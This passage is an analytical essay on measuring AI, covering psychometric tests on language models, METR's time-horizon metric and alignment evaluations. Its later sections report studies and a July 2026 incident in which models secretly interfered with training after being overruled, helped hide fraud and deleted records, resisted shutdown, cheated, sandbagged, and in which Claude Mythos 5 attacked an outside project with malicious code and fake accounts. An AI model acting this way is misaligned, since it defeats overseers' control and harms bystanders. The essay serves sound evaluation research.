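The students and chatbots have similar average scores but do well on different questions. Using logistic regression, Zeinfeld and colleagues flagged 10 of the 22 questions as working differently for the two groups, and 10 of 40 in a university entrance exam. Twenty runs of one chatbot are much less informative than 20 students, so the exact list of flagged questions is uncertain, but gaps of 40 or 50 points are still hard to dismiss. A chatbot that scores 75 per cent may well fail question 6, which a student with the same score can probably answer.

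Personality questionnaires have transferred even less well to language models. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two questionnaires to three models and compared the pattern of answers with people's. They concluded that the questionnaires did not measure similar constructs in models and people, and that the constructs might not exist in the models at all. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) did find a pattern in the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires, with one component accounting for 47.1 per cent of the variance between models.

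A component that large could come from a habit of answering in a certain way. Suppose a model agrees with whatever it reads. If every statement on a questionnaire describes an outgoing person, its answers will look perfectly consistent and it will score high for extraversion. If half the statements describe a shy person, the consistency disappears. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined this with 29 instruments, which vary in how well they separate a trait from such habits. The better the separation, the less consistent the models' answers appeared, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. Much of the consistency in the models' answers therefore seems to have come from answering habits, while people's answers stayed more consistent when the design separated those habits from the trait.

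### What a difficulty estimated from scores leaves out

Voudouris and colleagues object to item response theory when researchers apply it to only a table of results. Difficulty and ability are then defined in terms of each other, because a question counts as difficult if models fail it and a model counts as able if it passes questions that others fail. One question can be difficult because it requires a long calculation and another because its wording is ambiguous, yet both can receive the same difficulty estimate.

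The method therefore gives no rule for writing new questions. Someone who wants a question one unit harder than any existing one has to write candidates and test them on models. This is impossible when nobody can check the answers or the task is too dangerous to set, which are the cases where a regulator would most want to extrapolate.

Voudouris and colleagues do not see these problems as faults of item response theory itself. Psychologists who study working memory ask people to remember a list while dealing with distracting items. Theory predicts that the task gets harder if the distractors are the list items in a different order, and it explains why. Researchers can therefore say which version is harder before anybody takes the test. Some AI researchers now try to rate a task's demands in advance in a similar way.

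Their remaining objection is that a model's estimated ability depends on which other models are in the analysis, although its real ability does not. Suppose that, in the earlier table of invented scores, the middle model had been trained on leaked questions from the easy benchmark and scored 99 per cent on it instead of 95. The hard benchmark would then look 6.0 units harder than the easy one, and the new model's estimated capability would rise from 3.9 to 5.6, although its own answers had not changed.

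This objection is too broad. If the formula is correct, adding or removing models changes only the scale's zero point and unit, apart from random error, and Epoch fixes both by setting two models' scores at 130 and 150. The leaked questions make the formula wrong because the middle model does better on one benchmark than its general capability explains. Specialised training can have the same effect. An index built this way is therefore most reliable when models differ mainly in overall strength rather than in their specialities.

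### Is the theory hidden or absent?

Defenders of averages sometimes say that they simply report what happened and need no theory. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, reply that averaging already implies one. It corresponds to *classical test theory*, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error:

φ = θ + ε

The errors average zero and are unrelated to the true score, and every question counts equally as evidence.

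Jo and Wilson doubt that this suits language models. A tired student makes scattered mistakes, but a model may do consistently worse with a certain wording, setting or preceding conversation. Benchmark writers usually phrase each question once, in much the same style. If that style lowers a model's score by four points, a thousand more questions in the same style will make the estimate more precise without removing the error.

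They compared four theories on the same results, which came from testing seven openly available models on eight tasks, with several wordings of each question. The first two were classical test theory and item response theory. The third, the *cognitive diagnostic model*, describes an AI model by which skills it has mastered, such as addition and subtraction, which are both needed to answer "3 + 4 − 1". The fourth, a *Bayesian network*, also lets some skills depend on others.

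Averages and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order, though item response theory separated some of them more clearly and needed fewer questions. The scores differed more in what they meant. For example, one Qwen model was equally accurate at detecting sarcasm and at checking whether any word in a list belonged to a given category, but item response theory gave it a lower ability for sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier.

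The two theories of skills differed more seriously on social reasoning. Several AI models did badly at recommending films. Under the cognitive diagnostic model, only poor social reasoning could explain this. In the Bayesian network, Jo and Wilson had added a skill for knowledge of the world. Weakness in that skill explained much of the poor performance, so the AI models' estimated social reasoning was markedly better. Jo and Wilson chose both sets of skills only as a demonstration and don't claim that either is right. The data left the AI models' level of social reasoning uncertain, which a report of either result alone would have hidden.

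This answers part of the charge that AI evaluation is measurement without theory. Treating an average score as a capability assumes a measurement model, even if few people who compute averages have chosen that model. Without that step, an average of 62.5 per cent on a fixed set of questions only describes performance on those questions. But assuming that all questions count equally does not define mathematical reasoning or explain why an AI model fails. Koopmans likewise found that Burns and Mitchell's reference dates relied on an unstated assumption of a common pattern, which he compared to Spearman's factor. He did not think this assumption excused Burns and Mitchell.

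The hidden assumptions hardly affected the ranking of these seven models, but they determined which skill a model appeared to lack.

### Right once or right every time

An average also doesn't show whether a model always fails the same few questions or occasionally fails any of them. Suppose two models each get 97 per cent of answers right. The first always fails the same 3 questions in 100 and never fails the rest, so if it tries every question five times, it will get 97 per cent of them right every time. The second has a 3 per cent chance of failing any question on each try, so it will get only about 86 per cent right all five times. An employer could keep the first model away from what it can't do, but would have to check everything the second one did. A benchmark that asks each question only once can't distinguish the two models, and neither can a general score computed from such benchmarks.

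## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it can finish

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, runs a model several times on each task and judges the task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The score is therefore expressed in a familiar unit, and a task's difficulty doesn't depend on which models failed it. METR's chart of rising horizons has become one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

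### From a stopwatch to a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation times contractors who have about five years' experience on average and work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes counts as a 60-minute task. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

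METR then runs each model on each task, typically six to eight times, and fits a logistic curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in a study of how much its modelling choices matter. With logarithms to base 2, it is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the model's horizon. The slope β is how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. A computer program searches for the h and β that best fit the model's passes and fails. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly 50 per cent.

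Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) is 1.2 and the chance of success is 77 per cent.

| Human time | Chance of success (%) |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77 |
| 30 minutes | 65 |
| 1 hour | 50 |
| 2 hours | 35 |
| 4 hours | 23 |
| 8 hours | 14 |

METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing that by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings below the one-hour horizon, or about 12 minutes. A model with the same horizon but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80 per cent horizon of about 27 minutes. Two models with the same headline figure can therefore differ a good deal in reliability.

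The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A model also doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

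### What theory the horizon contains

The formula is a form of item response theory in which METR measures difficulty beforehand instead of estimating it from models' answers. This answers part of Voudouris and colleagues' objection to estimating difficulty from scores. Someone who wants a harder task can look for one that takes people longer, without first testing models on it.

But the formula doesn't explain why a model's failures should depend on human time. One possible reason is that longer tasks contain more steps where a model can go wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that a model might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. A model with a 60-minute horizon would then succeed on 84 per cent of 15-minute tasks but only 6 per cent of four-hour ones, a much steeper fall than in the table. METR tried a more flexible family of curves that includes this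 one, and it predicted held-out results about as well as the logistic curve did. The data therefore don't establish how the risk of failure builds up over a task.

The trend also has no theory behind it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the calculation doesn't use models' release dates. The roughly exponential rise is therefore a finding about the data, not something METR built in. But because the formula leaves out dates, computing power and training methods, it can't explain why horizons rise exponentially or predict how long they will continue to do so.

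### How well human time predicts success

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 models' results on METR's 228 tasks. METR had assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead. Their model predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 of their measures. They also confirmed that human time is a good guide to difficulty over the whole range. Between 2 and 30 minutes the curve is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for models than a 2-minute one. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

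Other features of a task also affect whether a model can finish it. If human time and the model's overall ability were the only factors, repeated attempts at the same task would all have the same result in about 60 per cent of cases, but the actual figure was 83 per cent. A model that passes a task once will probably pass it again, even if it fails other tasks of the same length.

The link between a task's length and a model's success is less reliable for tasks unlike METR's. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's creators, reviewed its limits for METR (2026). Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the fee for a job did not predict whether a model would succeed, although fees ought to reflect the hours needed. Kwa did not know why. Nguyen and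 Fithian cite two more cases where the link was weak, in understanding videos and in a broad range of paid work.

METR has also found that models do worse on untidy tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program does the scoring. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too poorly documented for anyone to use. The contractors also come to each task without knowing the project, which can inflate their times. On maintenance jobs on METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times faster. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours.

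### The trend and its error bars

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised the set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. The revision affected the recent trend more than the long one:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
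|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the first row match partly because METR did not rerun the earliest models and used their old results in both. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and concluded that it needs to define more carefully which tasks it wants to measure.

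The latest figures come from METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The report's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. They are improving on work that is hard to score, but still have limits there. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

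Long tasks are harder to measure because they are expensive to write and even more expensive to time. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set. It calculates that 80 per cent of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are probably the ones METR has most overestimated, which would inflate the time horizons of the strongest models.

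Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows how uncertain a horizon estimate can be. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published reduced the estimate to about 7 hours. When METR counted the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the estimate *fell* to 9 hours, because without those few failures to keep the curve shallow, it could drop more steeply through the long tasks and cross 50 per cent sooner.

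Errors in human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is half as long and the doubling time is unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, while the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3.

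An error that affects only the long tasks would distort the measured growth rate more. Suppose horizons appear to rise from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings at four months each. If the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, there were only two doublings, at six months each. Tom Cunningham, also of METR, has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times.

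Very long tasks are also hard to define. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) observes that most software projects lasting months can be divided up similarly. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage a year-long project in pieces, and a one-year horizon would have no clear meaning.

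### Do equal steps on the chart mean equal progress?

The most thorough criticism of such charts concerns the vertical axis. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that reading acceleration off any measure of AI capability has the same problem as reading it off Epoch's index, because no such measure has been shown to have equal units like those of the Celsius scale.

Lewis argues that time horizons are not an exception, because an hour of human time is not a unit of capability, even though its length is fixed. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two releases would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

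On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks a model passes. As a model's pass rate rises from 50 to 62 to 74 per cent, its horizon therefore grows from roughly one hour to four hours to sixteen. The horizon grows exponentially even though the pass rate rises steadily. Lewis suggests that this is because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability look exponential when expressed in human time. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions support this, since they find that a more able person's times are shorter by a roughly constant multiple.

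Lewis accepts that METR measured how long tasks take humans independently, so the good fit between horizons and scores is a discovery about tasks. Others who distrust ordinary benchmark scores accept horizons for this reason. Kwa defends horizons more narrowly, since he thinks the estimate for any one model is imprecise and the valuable result is the rate of improvement over several orders of magnitude.

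I think both sides are right, but about different claims. The claim that the task length at which models succeed half the time is doubling every 3.6 months concerns only hours and pass rates, so it can be true whatever capability turns out to be. It is also enough for someone who wants to know when models will manage a certain kind of software task. The claim that models become twice as capable every 3.6 months requires a theory connecting human time to capability, and nobody has one. A logarithmic axis does not supply that theory, because Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that equal multiples of time can require very different amounts of improvement. They also found that a direct estimate of each model's ability on the tasks, suitably rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good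 picture of ability on its tasks, with somewhat misleading units.

Lewis also questions the acceleration that METR and Epoch AI both found in 2024. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single actions, while most of the others have many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35 to 60 per cent. Steady progress would therefore look faster once models moved on to the multi-step tasks. Around the same time, developers of other benchmarks introduced many new tests of reasoning, which may have had a similar effect on Epoch's index. The two measures may therefore share a distortion, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it seems, though Lewis does not claim to have shown that the acceleration is an artefact.

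### What happens outside the test

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad alternative, because people care about them directly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how AI affects programmers' output. According to MIT Sloan's account, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

This does not contradict METR's measurements, because releasing software also involves deciding what to build, checking the code and fitting it into a product, and METR's self-contained tasks leave most of that out. The study does show that the amount of code written can't stand in for the amount of software people use. In METR's own trials with software engineers, the connection between time horizons and productivity was similarly loose. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and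 2026, the measured effect of AI on the engineers' productivity went from a loss of about 20 per cent to a gain of about 20 per cent, and the gain comes with many caveats.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's on its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted Epoch's capability scores into the longer figures, so the comparison partly tests that conversion. But METR's warnings about untidy work and other domains would lead us to expect a gap of roughly this size. Kwa gives another reason not to read a horizon as hours of labour saved. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so helping it takes longer each time.

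### The forecasting record

Forecasts from the original trend were too low. A one-hour horizon in March 2025, doubling every seven months, would have grown to about 7 hours by November 2026, when METR reported up to 27 hours. METR had projected that horizons would reach a working month (167 hours) in 2030. At the present pace, they would reach that length in the second half of 2027.

People who departed from the trend did not always do better. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. In January 2026 Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, mostly by extending the trend and allowing for its recent pace. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called this forecast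 much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. With a few weeks of the year left, the first forecast looks closer, although METR has changed the tasks since then, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Longer-range forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four shapes fitted the existing results equally well. Under one shape, models reach a 125-year horizon between mid-2031 and late 2033. Under another, they reach it between mid-2028 and early 2032. Results from more models of the present kind would narrow these ranges only if the shape stayed the same.

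Changes in training could alter the trend. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for METR's horizon tasks. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. Kwa concedes that developers could also train models on any task a program can mark, so it is hard to write such tasks without overstating how models do on real work. As in the Lucas critique, the relation between test scores and performance on other work may shift when developers change what they train for. Until someone can say which causes keep the trend going, Koopmans's phrase "an instrument of unknown reliability" describes it fairly well.

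The change in training may already have shortened the doubling time, but some people expect this effect to end. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, put progress at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of the computing budget and can no longer grow faster than the rest. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR reported in November, so the slowdown has not yet appeared.

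## Tests of how models are inclined to behave

A model that can finish 27 hours of skilled work can also do a lot of damage, so developers and regulators want to know what it is inclined to do as well as what it can do. To find out, they usually write a scenario in which misbehaving would help the model reach some goal, run the model through it many times and report how often it misbehaves. The count is usually sound, but it is much less certain that the model would behave the same way in other situations.

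### How a scenario becomes a rate

A tester can find out whether a model *can* write a phishing email by asking for one. But a model that misbehaves on request is only following instructions, so a test of inclination has to let the model choose whether to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes the same distinction in *Investigating models for misalignment*.

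*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical scenario. A language model works as a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The project's message history shows that the agent has twice objected to the way its team is about to train a model. The project leader has overruled the objection and restricted what the agent may post, but the agent can still change the files that control the training run. It can go along with the decision, refuse, interfere openly or interfere in secret. A second language model runs the simulation with an open-source tool called Petri, and a third reads each transcript and sorts it into one of these categories.

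Lynch and colleagues ran 12 models through this scenario 20 times each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any interference, but several interfered openly, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 runs.

Eleven runs out of 20 is a rate of 55 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 34 to 74 per cent. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent. More runs would narrow these ranges but would not correct for the choice of scenario. Lynch and colleagues were looking for striking failures, and they developed this scenario by trying versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model may have a low rate only because nobody found the version of the scenario in which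 it would misbehave. Lynch and colleagues therefore warn against using the rates to rank models.

An invented example shows how much the choice of scenarios can matter. Model A often breaks rules when it is stuck on a task but rarely helps a user hide fraud, and model B does the reverse. Two test builders write 100 scenarios each.

| Scenarios | Model A misbehaves (%) | Model B misbehaves (%) |
|---|---|---|
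| Stuck on a task | 40 | 10 |
| User wants help hiding fraud | 5 | 30 |
| First builder's set: 80 stuck, 20 fraud | 33 | 14 |
| Second builder's set: 20 stuck, 80 fraud | 12 | 26 |

The first builder would report that A misbehaves more than twice as often as B, and the second would report the opposite. Both would be counting correctly, because a rate of misbehaviour depends on the set of scenarios as well as the model. ImageNet scores also depended on the choice of pictures, but changing the pictures hardly changed the ranking of the systems. There is less reason to expect stable rankings with temptations, which can differ from one another much more than two sets of photographs do. A tester who knew how often each temptation arises in real use could weight the scenarios accordingly, as the post office does when it draws envelopes from its own mail. Nobody has such figures for a general-purpose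 agent, and the rarest situations may do the most harm.

The scoring rule matters too, because a model can fail in opposite ways in one scenario. In another of Lynch and colleagues' stories, the founder of a failed company wants help hiding from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped him mislead the investors and deleted the record of the payment. In another, it refused to send the misleading notice. In a third, it first helped him, then warned the investors from his own laptop after he told it to stop. A test that counted only complicity in fraud might treat the third run as a success.

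AISI's tests show how much a model's behaviour can depend on where a scenario begins. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. In a later round with newer Claude models, AISI again found no spontaneous sabotage. But when an added test began with the model already partway through an act of sabotage, most of the models sometimes continued it.

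### The comparison with ape language

In the 1960s and 1970s several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's utterances was 16 signs long and just repeated a request for an orange. An ape that signs almost at random until it gets a treat will sometimes produce an apt pair of signs, and nobody had worked out how often this would happen by chance.

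Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI *scheming* was repeating these mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at AISI, wanted better evidence because they took the danger seriously.

Summerfield and colleagues first complain about anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out computer programs. They point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and that the prompts are not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

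Summerfield and colleagues also found that many studies had no proper control condition, much as Lombroso counted jutting ears among prisoners but not among similar people outside prison. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, which they accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. In a study of *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test), researchers had told the model to give wrong answers, so the result may show only that models follow instructions.

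Summerfield and colleagues' most useful suggestion is to check whether a result depends on the story in the prompt. Researchers have told models to solve a series of mathematics problems and then, partway through, to shut themselves down. Some models sometimes kept working. As a control, one could give a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as often, the contradiction would explain the shutdown result, and there would be no need to suppose that the model wanted to survive. In a study where models blackmailed an employee, the researchers had closed off other ways of reaching the goal, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would choose blackmail when it had alternatives.

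The last complaint is about words such as "pretending", which appears 137 times in one paper. Summerfield and colleagues doubt that the word suits a system that can play many roles and has no single underlying identity. They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't predict how he behaves offstage.

Researchers who run such tests often defend them as existence proofs. One early study, in which a model traded on inside information and then lied about it, explicitly drew no conclusions about how likely this was in practice. That is a fair defence of the study, but not of people who cite it as evidence of an inclination. Lynch and colleagues also say that developers need concrete examples of failure before they can build safeguards. They were not replying to Summerfield and colleagues, but their methods meet some of the complaints. They report how often each behaviour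 occurred, publish the transcripts and compare similar runs to judge whether a model missed the harm or recognised it and went ahead. They treat a model's written reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect what produced the action.

A model that ignores an order to stop is dangerous whatever the reason, but the dessert test would be worth running because the reason helps predict what the model will do elsewhere. If contradictory instructions caused the problem, removing the contradiction should solve it. If the model was protecting itself, it should also resist shutdown when its instructions are clear.

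### Knowing the right answer

Many safety benchmarks simply ask questions, without an invented story. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each model a general capability score, based on the first principal component of its results on ordinary benchmarks, and correlated this with its scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high, including those for a test of common misconceptions and for questions about whether an action is morally acceptable. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by making a model more capable. Other tests, such as those of how well a model resists attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers, correlated much less with capability.

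The models in that study are long out of date, but Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026, when rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. More capable models may really be more truthful, so a high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is useless. But a model can answer a moral question correctly because it has learned what people approve of, and may still act differently when it has a task to finish. AISI measured this difference in 2026, after an incident in one of its own tests.

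### Replaying the July incident

In July 2026, while testing how well models could attack computer networks, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project unconnected to the test and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

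Some of Summerfield and colleagues' complaints don't apply here, because the maintainer was real and nobody had designed the test to bring out this behaviour. But the test did contain contradictions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, because of configuration errors, the instructions for some challenges prohibited the intended route to the data. In 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route.

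AISI based an experiment on this incident, which on its own is only an anecdote. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. When a model's earlier work on a long task takes up too much space, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the responses, so nothing the model did reached the internet. The investigators could therefore change what the model had been told and keep everything else the same, a kind of experiment that Koopmans thought economists could rarely perform.

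The investigators first added facts that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They ran the model 25 times with no additions, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16. The additions did not reduce the attack rate, and even with all 16 the model continued the attack in every run. The investigators then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

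In separate runs, the investigators asked Mythos 5 about the attack instead of letting it continue. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. The clarifications changed its answers but not its actions, so a questionnaire about the ethics of hacking would have been badly misleading about what it would do. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) notes that because these were separate runs, the findings don't mean the model received a warning and then attacked in every trial.

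One possible reading is that Mythos 5 usually obeyed an explicit prohibition but did not infer one from the fact that its target was a bystander. This reading is tentative because the prohibition was added to all 16 clarifications and might have worked less well alone. It still suggests that "how inclined is this model to attack outsiders?" has no single answer, because the inclination depends on whether someone has explicitly forbidden the attack.

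Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued it. The gap between answers and actions also depended on the question. When the investigators asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

The investigators also found that, depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked contained any explicit written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking otherwise. In 90 per cent of its answers, for example, it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of human programmers keep.

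All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", the kind of mental term that Summerfield and colleagues distrust, but here the investigators considered a more ordinary explanation. If the model were merely bad at reasoning, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion, and less capable models should have made more mistakes. Instead, Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models. It is unclear from the results whether the invalid reasons caused the attack. According to Tech Times UK, AISI cautioned that these reasons may only have justified a strategy the model was already pursuing.

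Anthropic's own replays gave similar results. According to Tech Times UK, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in 2 per cent of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5 per cent when researchers added evidence that the targets were real people. XenoSpectrum adds that recognising harm early made attacks less common, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. Like AISI's sabotage tests, a replay that begins halfway through measures a model's inclination to stop, which is different from its inclination to start.

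### Eight models in new scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. They ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts on a permitted target. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reasons it wrote down when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Main reason given for not doing so |
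|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both score zero, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 might well attack where the obstacles were smaller, so its zero may partly measure capability. In the replays of the July incident, where the preparations were already under way, it frequently continued the attack, as did Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, whose rates in the table are 1 per cent or less. The replays counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, which is a broader definition than the table's, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Even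 so, these three models would look much safer to someone who saw only the table than to someone who saw only the replays.

Among OpenAI's models, the attack rate rose with capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September that Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. Ren and colleagues had worried that safety scores would improve simply because models became more capable. On this test, greater capability may instead have worsened the score, because a more capable model can overcome more of the obstacles.

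### When a model recognises the test

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models simply recognised that they were in a test, which is called *evaluation awareness*. In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that AISI was testing its alignment. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

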